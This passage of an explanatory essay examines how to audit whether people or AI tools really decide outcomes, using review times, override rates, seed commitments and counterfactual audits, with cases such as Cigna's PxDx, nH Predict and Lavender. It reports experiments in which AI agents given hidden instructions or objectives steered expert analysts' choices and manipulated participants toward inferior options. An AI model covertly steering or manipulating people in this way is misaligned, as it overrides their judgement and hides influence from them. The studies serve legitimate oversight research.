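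False alarms limit what such a test can prove. API-TAIL requires that no honest provider in its evaluation face more than a 10% chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tested 20 honest providers at a 10% false-alarm rate, about two would look dishonest. A positive result is therefore a good reason to demand logs or a proof, but not enough to establish that a provider is dishonest. The test also judges a batch of replies as a whole, so it cannot show a claimant which model handled her own claim.

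### Choosing among valid answers

Even a perfect proof shows only that a model gave a certain output for a certain input, not that the output determined the outcome. Ruth and Sam could both receive advice with flawless proofs, and Ruth would still decide for herself. The input may also be wrong. If an employer reports March's income twice, the office can still prove that the model returned "refuse" for the inflated income.

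An office can also use valid proofs to disguise a human choice. Suppose a model refuses a borderline claim in 20% of runs with different seeds. An official who wants a refusal can run it until one appears and discard the other answers. The probability of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.8³, about 49%, in three runs and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%, in ten. The office can then prove that the model produced the refusal, even though the official chose the outcome.

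Rerunning takes little compute because the office only has to prove the answer it keeps. By Solberg's figures, running a model ten times takes less than a quarter of the GPU time of one proof.

An auditor may notice if the office does this often. Suppose all 1,000 claims are borderline in the same way. Running each claim once should give about 200 refusals, whereas running each up to ten times until the model refuses would give about 890. But if the office targets only ten claimants, it adds about seven refusals on average. The total would typically vary by about 13 from chance alone, so seven extra would not stand out.

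The existing systems offer limited protection against this. Song explicitly does not cover a provider that keeps redrawing its own random number. In Sable, the seed depends on a number supplied by the client, so the provider cannot choose it. That protects an office from its vendor but not a claimant from the office, because the office is the client and can ask again with a new number.

The office could set the model to pick the most probable token every time, which removes the random choice. But it could still try different wordings of the question until one produced a refusal. The commitment therefore has to cover the wording and any other instructions as well as the weights.

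### One numbered run for each case

A better remedy is to commit in advance to one numbered run for each case. For the benefits office, this could work as follows:

1. Before any claims arrive, the office commits to the model, the instructions and the rule for turning an output into advice.
2. Each claim gets a number on arrival. At the end of the day, the office sends the regulator the root of a Merkle tree containing that day's claims and their data.
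3. The regulator then publishes a random number. The seed for claim 417 is the hash of that number together with "claim 417, run 1".
4. The office runs the model and logs the output in a hash chain. Only run 1 counts.
5. If the run crashes, the office logs the failure and repeats the run with the same seed.

The order matters because the office has to finalize the claim's data before it can learn the seed. If it secretly runs the model again with the same data and seed, it gets the same answer, so it gains nothing. This works best with exact arithmetic like Sable's. With ordinary rounding, a rerun occasionally gives a different answer, and the office could still keep the one it preferred.

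Logging every run helps in such cases and also reveals suspicious patterns. If 3% of runs crash overall but 40% crash for claimants who have complained about the office, an auditor should ask why. But an office that keeps its own log can leave out runs it wants to hide. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, proposes to address this with network taps that capture evidence of what the computers do. The operator commits to the records before inspectors choose a random sample, which they rerun on isolated machines. The taps would not detect a run on a computer outside the network.

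Sampling saves money but can miss rare cheating. If the office has replaced the proper output in ten of its 1,000 claims, an inspector who checks 100 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. At Sable's price, the office could instead prove the outputs for all 1,000 claims for about $64, if each fits within 4,096 tokens. It would have to store about 140 gigabytes of proofs.

The office could still get a second answer by withdrawing claim 417, changing a detail and resubmitting it as claim 1,003 with a new seed. The log should link all claims from the same person and record a reason for each withdrawal, so that an auditor can check whether the office withdrew claims mainly when it disliked the first answer.

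## What review times and override rates show

Proving that the model returned "refuse" for claim 417 does not show whether the official who signed the refusal read the claim. Many organisations already record how long she had the file open and how often she departs from the AI's advice. If she spent less time on a file than anyone would need to read it, she cannot have judged it on its contents. If she never disagrees with the AI, her review may be adding nothing. Both patterns can indicate rubber-stamping, but constant agreement has more innocent explanations than a very short review time.

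### Whether there was time to read the files

An auditor can often check the first clue from the caseload alone. Suppose five officials settle the benefits office's 1,000 claims in a five-day week, so each handles 40 claims a day. Each official works 450 minutes a day and spends 90 of them on phone calls and meetings, which leaves 360 minutes, or 9 per claim. If a file takes 12 minutes to read, she can read at most 30 of her 40 files. She must either sign the other 10 unread or read more than 10 only in part. Over the week, at least 250 of the 1,000 claims cannot get a full review.

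If an official has T minutes for n claims and each file takes r minutes to read, the share of files she cannot have read in full is at least 1 − T/(n × r). For example, if she has time to read 30 files a day and handles 100 claims, that share is at least 70%.

The result depends heavily on r, the reading time per file. If a file takes only 5 minutes, 40 files need 200 minutes and the calculation proves nothing. An organisation under suspicion will argue for a short reading time, so an auditor should use the shortest plausible time. The calculation also gives only a minimum, because an official with plenty of time may still sign without reading.

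If the office logs the time spent on each file, the spread is more informative than the average. An average of 9 minutes could mean 9 minutes for every claim, or 18 minutes for half of them and almost none for the rest. An official who spends 20 seconds each on a two-page file and a forty-page file is probably not reading the longer one. But logged times can be too long or too short. A file left open over lunch looks like an hour's review, while an official who reads 50 files on paper and then signs them together appears to have spent a second on each.

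### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's claim review system, PxDx, checks whether the company accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a company doctor signs the denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, saw internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

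Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a proposed class action in California. It says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

The most time a doctor could have spent per claim can be calculated from just a count of claims, which avoids the dispute over the average. According to a Cigna scorecard that the reporters saw, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she worked only on those claims for eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays, without breaks, she had just under 10 seconds per claim. Former doctors said that the scorecard's figures represented denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

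The parties disagree partly about what the doctor was supposed to decide. Ten seconds might be enough to compare two codes with a familiar policy, but the computer had already checked whether the codes matched the list. Ten seconds is not enough to study a patient's medical records and decide whether the patient needed the test, and former employees said the doctors never saw those records. In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test as "not medically necessary", although the test had confirmed that the patient had a deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

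Even if PxDx identified claims that Cigna was entitled to deny, as the company argues, that doesn't show that the doctors made the decisions. The people who maintained the list seem to have held much of the effective authority. In 2014, Cigna staff added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating that the company would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying.

Cigna also gave its doctors a reason to hurry. A ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes a monthly dashboard on which more than 70 Cigna doctors could compare how many cases they had handled. Three former medical directors took the dashboard as a message that Cigna valued speed. Cigna told the reporters that it expects "thorough, objective, independent and accurate reviews".

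No court has yet decided how carefully the doctors reviewed these claims. The judge removed three plaintiffs from the Californian case because they lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A patient may therefore lose before anyone examines a review time, and the insurer, rather than the patient, knows which system handled the claim. By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would continue until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

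### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The lawsuits over nH Predict are about whether staff had to follow its predictions, not how fast they worked. The tool compares a patient with six million others in its database and predicts, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a nursing home. Its maker, naviHealth, manages such care for several insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, since 2020.

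Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself. Another patient, insured by UnitedHealthcare, had a predicted stay of 15 days and lost her coverage a couple of days after that period ended. Judges later ruled in favour of both patients.

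The *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's recommendations. STAT reported that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who did not comply risked losing their jobs.

UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether patients still need care.

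This account could innocently explain the suspicious dates. If coordinators schedule reviews around the predicted discharge date, denials will cluster there even if the doctors ignore the prediction, because that is when they see the cases. To test this, an auditor could check how many of those reviews end in an extension, and whether the extensions go to the patients who have recovered least.

The 1% target is also ambiguous. If it applies to the total, individual stays can still differ widely from their predictions. For example, if 100 patients are each predicted to stay 17 days, 50 stays of 12 days and 50 of 22 would exactly match the predicted total of 1,700 days. But staff who have to meet such a target need an early discharge to offset each late one, whatever condition their patients are in. Coordinators under this pressure could influence denials by choosing which cases to refer to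 a doctor, even if they don't deny any themselves.

One document that Ross and Herman obtained is harder to reconcile with UnitedHealth's account. Two days before the 85-year-old patient was denied coverage, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. That was in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and another company insured the patient. The document shows that a naviHealth doctor once used the prediction to justify ending coverage, but not that this was the practice under UnitedHealth.

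The plaintiffs also cite a US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But when naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealth in July 2019, it brought its staff, procedures and software, so the increase doesn't show which of them was responsible.

A widely quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict is weaker evidence still. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) explains that it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. For 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which reveal little about the other 9,980 cases. Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal.

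A lawsuit against UnitedHealth may produce better evidence. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to produce documents on how naviHealth had evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also disclose whether the designers of nH Predict meant it to replace doctors' decisions, but it does not have to disclose the source code. The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. UnitedHealth has agreed to produce data on the number of notices it issued to end coverage, which would let the plaintiffs try to estimate whether the doctors had the capacity to review those cases.

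In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denied the main allegations. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

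### A rejection at 1:50 in the morning

Job applicants cannot see how long anyone spent on their application, but they know when the answer arrived. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. When the judge let the case proceed in July 2024, she mentioned this timing among the allegations that made automatic rejection plausible.

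Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions. The case is still in progress. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026. Workday also argued that California's civil rights laws do not apply, which the judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. These rulings address only whether the claims can go ahead and leave open whether the software rejected Mobley.

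A person probably didn't read the application at that hour, though the employer could have recruiters in another time zone. Even if software rejected him, the timing doesn't show whose criteria it applied. An employer can ask whether applicants hold a required licence and have the software reject everyone who answers "no". As with the shop's card terminal, the choice is then the employer's. If applicants gave the same answers to the employer's screening questions but only some were rejected within the hour, a fixed rule about those answers could not explain the difference.

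A slow rejection does not prove that a person was involved either, because software can easily hold an email until Monday morning.

### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published allegations by six Israeli intelligence officers that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. The officers said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, even though the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

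The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers' recollections, and outsiders have no logs to check it against, but accounts from several people who did the work still deserve some weight. The army's statement about independent examination describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both can be true. If the officers are right about both the error rate and the check they made, that check could have caught few of the errors. Out of 1,000 people marked, about 100 would be mistakes, and confirming that a target was male would reveal only the women and girls among them.

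### Why an override rate needs an error rate

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, so formally it was only advice. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed 0.58% of the profiles. Possible reasons included a lack of time, fear of criticism from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the scheme in 2019, so no court had to decide whether the clerks or the program had chosen the profiles.

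The figure alone does not settle this, because clerks would also rarely change profiles if the program was accurate, if most cases were easy, or if, like Ruth, they read each file and agreed.

An override rate has two parts: the errors a reviewer catches and the correct advice she wrongly rejects. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct advice she overrides, then

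Override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The table shows how three offices could score on 1,000 claims each.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice from the AI | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Correct advice overridden | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% | 10% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 2 | 182 | 116 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but reviewers catch 90% of the AI's errors in A and only 9% in B. Office C has the highest override rate because a manager worried that a low rate would look like rubber-stamping and told staff to override one claim in ten. Staff choose the claims at random, which on average corrects 2 errors and creates 98 new ones. The office would have made fewer errors by accepting all the AI's advice.

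A low override rate becomes strong evidence once the AI's error rate is known. The number of errors caught can't exceed the number of overrides, so the share of errors caught is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, the clerks caught at most 5.8% of the errors, but they could have caught all of them if only 0.5% were wrong.

An auditor can estimate the error rate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the advice. Appeals are a poor substitute, as the nH Predict figures show. Cases seeded with deliberately wrong advice give a more direct measure of the share of errors caught. All these methods are harder to use when there is no agreed right answer, as may be the case when deciding what kind of help is best for an unemployed person. The auditor can then only compare how often the clerk and an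 independent colleague depart from the advice.

The direction of the overrides is also informative. If all of an official's overrides turn grants into refusals, she may be responding to a budget target rather than to the files. An override rate also does not count disagreement acted on before the final step, such as when a clerk changes a questionnaire answer so that the program returns the profile she wants.

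Review times and override rates are more useful together. Suppose an official signs 95% of claims within ten seconds, spends fifteen minutes on each of the rest, and overrides the AI in half of those. Her overall override rate is 2.5%, which doesn't show how differently she treats the two groups. She is probably using some quick signal to pick out doubtful claims and exercising real judgement on those. For the other 95%, the AI's advice determines the outcome unless her ten-second glance would catch a mistake.

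### Traces that outsiders can collect

Organisations usually keep their review logs and override rates internal. The Cigna and naviHealth figures came from leaked documents and former employees, and lawyers are now seeking more through the courts. People affected by decisions can still gather some evidence themselves.

Claimants can start with the letters they receive. Suppose an advice group collects refusals from the benefits office and finds 120 with the same official's signature and the same date. If she had 360 minutes for reviews that day, she spent an average of at most 3 minutes on each. Finding more letters can only lower that figure, so the group doesn't need a complete set. The office may reply that she reviewed the claims over several days and signed them together, which the group can test by checking whether she signed a similar number on other days. The office may also say that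 the letters carry a manager's name although someone else reviewed the files. That would explain the count, but it would mean that the person named in the letter did not make the decision.

Applicants can compare how long they waited and when they received an answer. One rejection at 1:50 a.m. could come from a reviewer in another time zone, but hundreds spread evenly over nights and weekends would be hard to explain without software. A supposedly automatic service that slows down outside office hours may rely on people.

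Public bodies often publish their caseloads and staff numbers, or must release them on request, and these are enough for a rough capacity calculation. Appeal statistics can show where to look. Ross and Herman found in a federal database that appeals against denials by private Medicare plans rose 58% between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 150,000. The database covers only some appeals and does not show whether an algorithm had any part in the denials.

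The prediction is much harder to get. A Wisconsin lawyer who represents nursing home patients told Ross and Herman that she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth says it routinely shares the findings, though not the report, with doctors and patients. Without the predicted date, a patient who loses coverage on day 17 cannot tell that the algorithm had estimated 16.6 days.

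## Experiments that change the AI's advice

Even if the patient who lost her coverage on day 17 had obtained the predicted date, she could not tell whether a doctor who had never seen the prediction would have stopped her coverage on the same day. An insurer or agency can answer that kind of question by running a counterfactual audit on its own reviewers, and so can a regulator with the power to demand one.

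### Running a counterfactual audit

In the benefits office, a counterfactual audit could work like this:

1. Draw 200 claims at random from the ordinary flow, including those that look like obvious refusals.
2. Prepare two versions of the advice for each claim, "refuse" and "grant", with the reasons and figures that the AI would normally display. If the screen showed "refuse" beside an income far below the limit, officials would react to the mismatch and not to the advice.
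3. Let a random number choose the version for each claim, and store the choices where the office cannot change them.
4. Show the advice on the usual screen. The officials must not know which claims are in the audit, and neither should their managers.
5. Note each official's decision, but stop it from taking effect. A colleague who knows about the audit then settles the claim properly.
6. Subtract the share of refusals among claims marked "grant" from the share among claims marked "refuse". The result is the flip rate.

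The random number in the third step removes the confounding that made Ruth's ordinary records useless, because the facts of a claim no longer affect the advice given on it. In the last step, every claim has to stay in its randomly assigned group. Some officials will question odd advice or ask for a second run, and an auditor who dropped those claims would discard the cases in which officials resisted the AI.

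About half of the 200 claims will show the opposite of the AI's real advice. An official who saw only audit claims would soon notice that the advice was no better than chance and stop relying on it. The auditor can avoid this by mixing the audit claims with many ordinary ones. If 5% of the office's 1,000 weekly claims are in the audit, the officials together see reversed advice on about 25 claims a week, and the audit takes four weeks.

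### How many claims are enough

With n claims in each group, the 95% margin of error on the flip rate is about

1.96 × √(p1(1 − p1)/n + p0(1 − p0)/n)

Suppose officials refuse 90 of the 100 claims marked "refuse" and 10 of the 100 marked "grant". The flip rate is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Each term under the root is 0.09/100, so the root is about 0.042 and the margin is about 0.08. The true flip rate probably lies between 0.72 and 0.88, so 200 claims are plenty to show that the advice largely determines the outcome.

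Weak influence takes far more claims to measure:

| p1 | p0 | Claims in each group | Flip rate and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 25 | 0.80 ± 0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 100 | 0.10 ± 0.14 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 800 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |

In the third row, the auditor could not rule out that the advice had no effect. An office that wants a reassuring result can therefore run a small audit and announce that it found no significant influence. The margin shows how much influence such an audit could have missed.

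The formula treats the claims as independent, but claims that the same official settles tend to have similar outcomes. An audit of five officials also provides little evidence about the other 500 in the agency, though it can still separate extreme cases. With 40 claims each, Sam's estimated flip rate would be about 0.90 ± 0.14 and Ruth's about 0 ± 0.31. An office with four officials like Sam and one like Ruth would average 0.72, which describes none of them, so the auditor should look at each official's results as well as the total.

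### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that used this method on professional analysts. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI programming agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the trial. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity.

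To reach an estimate, each analyst had to make four choices that had no single right answer. A coin flip secretly set which option the agent would favour in each choice, according to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026). The agent had a hidden instruction to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the work reached that choice and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or conceal unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

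The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Coin flips alone would have produced 50%, so the follow rate overstates the agent's influence. To convert it into a flip rate, call the two options A and B. The agent favours A half the time and B half the time, so the follow rate *F* is the average of p1, the share of analysts who choose A when the agent favours A, and 1 − p0, the share who choose B when it favours B:

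*F* = (p1 + 1 − p0)/2

Rearranging gives p1 − p0 = 2*F* − 1, which is 0.72 when *F* = 0.86, so the agent's leaning moved the analysts' choices by 72 percentage points. The table below applies the same formula to the follow rates from 新智元 for the four choices.

| Choice | Options | Follow rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
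| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count more | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels adjusted for differences between farms | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service, or all members | 81% | 62 points |

If no analyst chose an option because the agent opposed it, then 72 of every 100 choices depended on the agent and 28 did not. Half of those 28 matched the agent's leaning by luck, and adding these 14 to the 72 gives the 86. The 95% interval for the flip rate runs from 60 to 83 points. This is a little wider than the formula above would give for 200 independent choices, as expected when each analyst made four of the choices.

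KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the choices, the agent argued for its side before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. One could object that a flip rate is bound to be high among people who had not made up their minds, and that they might have resisted if they had cared.

In 38 cases in the trial, an analyst had already stated a preference when the agent gave its opinion. These analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, a difference the paper puts at 53 points. The sample is small, and people who state a preference early may differ from those who don't, but the coin determined whether the agent agreed with them, so the comparison is fair. One analyst read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote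 a detailed plan before asking the agent to build it. The agent wrote the code and then argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. With only 50 people, the trial could have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans. Nearly a third of the analysts had worked in data analysis for two years or less. All the analysts were new to the subject of farm advice, and an agricultural economist might have had firmer views about whether to measure yield per hectare.

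### A small effect at the last step

A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this had a much weaker effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's leaning made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. But the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because each analyst made only one recommendation, which left about 25 recommendations in each group and a gap of about four.

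By the time the agent gave this last piece of advice, the earlier choices had largely determined the analysts' recommendations, so an auditor who randomised only the last piece might have wrongly concluded that the analysts decided for themselves. Each earlier choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the recommendation mostly depended on whether the estimate fell above or below the board's threshold of only 3% to 4%. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agent's four coin-flipped leanings to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or discontinuing the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

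Suppose the AI in the benefits office first works out which payments count as income and then advises "grant" or "refuse". An official may sometimes reject the advice but never question the income figure that makes one answer look obvious. An audit therefore has to change the intermediate results as well as the final advice.

### How far the analyst trial reaches

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, which prevents a team from trying many analyses and reporting the most striking one. However, they registered it after 17 of the 50 participants had started, so in principle they could have shaped the plan around early results. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which almost any sensible analysis would find, but it matters more for the smaller effects.

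The task was fictional and the data were synthetic, so nobody lost anything if an analyst chose badly. People might argue harder with an agent when their own company's money depends on the answer, but they might also have less time to do so.

The agent's behaviour was artificial too, since a hidden instruction told it to take sides. But the agent was not neutral without that instruction either. With no assigned leanings, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts who follow an ordinary agent would therefore tend to make the same choices, and several teams using the same model could appear to confirm one another's findings.

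Because both options were defensible every time, the trial does not show that the analysts would have accepted a mistake. Deferring to a competent assistant on a close call can be a sensible way to save time. The analysts who used the agent also did better work in other respects. Reviewers who did not know who had used it found serious errors in 3 of the 50 analyses done with it and 6 of the 11 done by analysts who chose to work without it. Because those 11 made that choice themselves, the gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups of analysts. Still, even when a high flip rate shows that an AI determined an outcome, the outcome may be better as a result.

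Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated options for everyday decisions, talked to an AI adviser, and then rated the options again. The decisions were financial or emotional, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Each had one option that was best under the stated conditions and three worse ones. Some advisers were neutral, while others had a hidden objective that awarded them 100 points for getting the person to prefer a particular worse option and none for the best one.

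The hidden objective raised the share of people who preferred the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and up to 20 in the emotional ones. Giving the adviser a set of known manipulation techniques did not reliably increase the effect. Both increases are well below the analysts' 72 points, which fits the idea that people are harder to sway when one option really is better, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that the comparison is only suggestive. Participants in the second experiment were also stating preferences about imaginary situations, and some suspected an ulterior motive without prompting.

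### A judge with and without a risk score

Few organisations have run such an experiment on decisions about real people. One took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release people after an arrest and whether to demand cash bail. Courts in many parts of the United States give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. In Dane County, the judge saw the score in only a randomly chosen half of the cases.

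Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues published the first results in 2023, covering just under 1,900 cases. They found that showing the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the defendants did afterwards. With about 950 cases in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is at most 4.5 percentage points, so the researchers could have missed a change in a few decisions in every hundred, but not in a quarter of them. A later analysis of the same experiment found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions. Wang and Baiocchi describe this analysis as comparing the judge alone, the score alone and the two together.

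A result like this can undermine the credit officials give to a tool. Suppose a county introduces a risk score, its jail population falls by 20% over the next two years, and the sheriff credits the algorithm. The before-and-after comparison alone can't show whether the score caused the fall. If an experiment finds that the judge makes nearly the same decisions with the score as without it, the fall probably has another cause, such as a change in prosecution policy or fewer arrests.

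But a small effect in an experiment of this kind does not prove that a judge would resist a wrong score. The Dane County experiment hid the advice in half of the cases and never reversed it. As the example of a competent Sam showed, removing the AI may change few outcomes even if the official would accept any advice it gave. A small effect is more informative when the advice often differs from what the person would have decided alone.

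The hidden half of an experiment can supply this information. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a tool can run silently, so that researchers record its recommendation without showing it to anyone. Suppose another judge's decisions match the recommendation in 70% of cases when it is hidden and 75% when it is visible. A court that looked only at the visible cases would report a follow rate of 75%, which overstates the tool's influence because the judge would have agreed with most of those recommendations anyway. The tool disagreed with the judge's own view in about 30 cases out of 100, and showing the recommendation increased agreement by only 5. If agreement had been 98% when the recommendation was hidden, a small effect would have meant little, because the tool and the judge would rarely have disagreed in the first place.

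Hiding a score is easier to justify than falsifying one, because a defendant whose score is hidden still gets the kind of hearing everyone had before the court adopted the tool. A court that wants to know whether its judges would follow a wrong score will probably have to test them on fictional defendants.

### Influence that grows or fades

The judge in Dane County kept switching between cases with a score and cases without one. If the scores taught the judge to pay more attention to, say, missed court dates, the judge would have done so even when the score was hidden. Decisions in the two groups would then look alike even though the tool had changed the judge's thinking. Imai and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no sign of them, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect them, as the researchers themselves acknowledge.

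Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects of giving people an AI adviser. They define them in terms of what happens to the person the decision is about, for instance whether a patient recovers. Suppose officials without any AI settle 80% of claims correctly, and the following happens when the office introduces one:

| Officials' experience | Claims settled correctly |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80% |
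| Using the AI for the first time | 86% |
| Using the AI after six months with it on every claim | 78% |
| Working without the AI after six months with it | 74% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 6 points. The habituation effect is the change between first use and use after long exposure, here a loss of 8 points, perhaps because officials have stopped reading the files. Together they make up the global effect, a loss of 2 points compared with never having had the AI. The skilling effect compares officials who lose the AI after long exposure with those who never had it. Here it is a loss of 6 points, which suggests that the officials who lost the AI have forgotten how to assess a claim.

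A one-week trial in this office would show a gain of 6 points, which would favor using the AI. A six-month trial that showed the advice on a random half of each official's claims could also mislead. Officials who have become worse at working alone would be less accurate on the claims without advice, making the AI look better in comparison. If their accuracy ended up at 78% with the AI and 74% without it, the trial would show a gain of 4 points, even though the office would have been more accurate if it had never installed the AI.

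Flip rates can drift for the same reasons. A sceptical official may start with a flip rate of 0.2 and reach 0.8 after the AI has been right for months. Her flip rate may instead fall if the AI makes an embarrassing mistake in her first week. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which early errors made people rely less on an algorithm later. An organisation that measured the flip rate only at launch therefore cannot use that figure two years later to show that its staff still make the decisions.

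Wang and Baiocchi propose separating the four effects by randomising officials instead of cases. Some officials always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at different dates, and some lose it at different dates. This requires many more officials than a test that gives each official both kinds of claim, so a small office may have to settle for repeating a simple audit every few months.

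### Seeded cases

An organisation can learn a lot from a smaller experiment that plants errors in a few pieces of advice and leaves the rest unchanged. The auditor takes a claim with a clear right answer, attaches the wrong advice, and records whether the official catches the error.

The ICO's *Human review*, guidance for technical and compliance staff, suggests a similar test, "mystery shopping", as an option rather than a step it expects organisations to take. The organisation supplies "deliberately misleading information" when the reviewer disagrees with the AI, to make sure that her input is meaningful. That seems to test whether a reviewer who has formed a different view will stick to it, whereas planting wrong advice from the start tests whether she forms one at all. The ICO does not explain how to run either kind of test, but it does expect organisations to document the sampling method,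 sample size and acceptable error rate for their human reviews. An office that sets a pass mark for seeded cases in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

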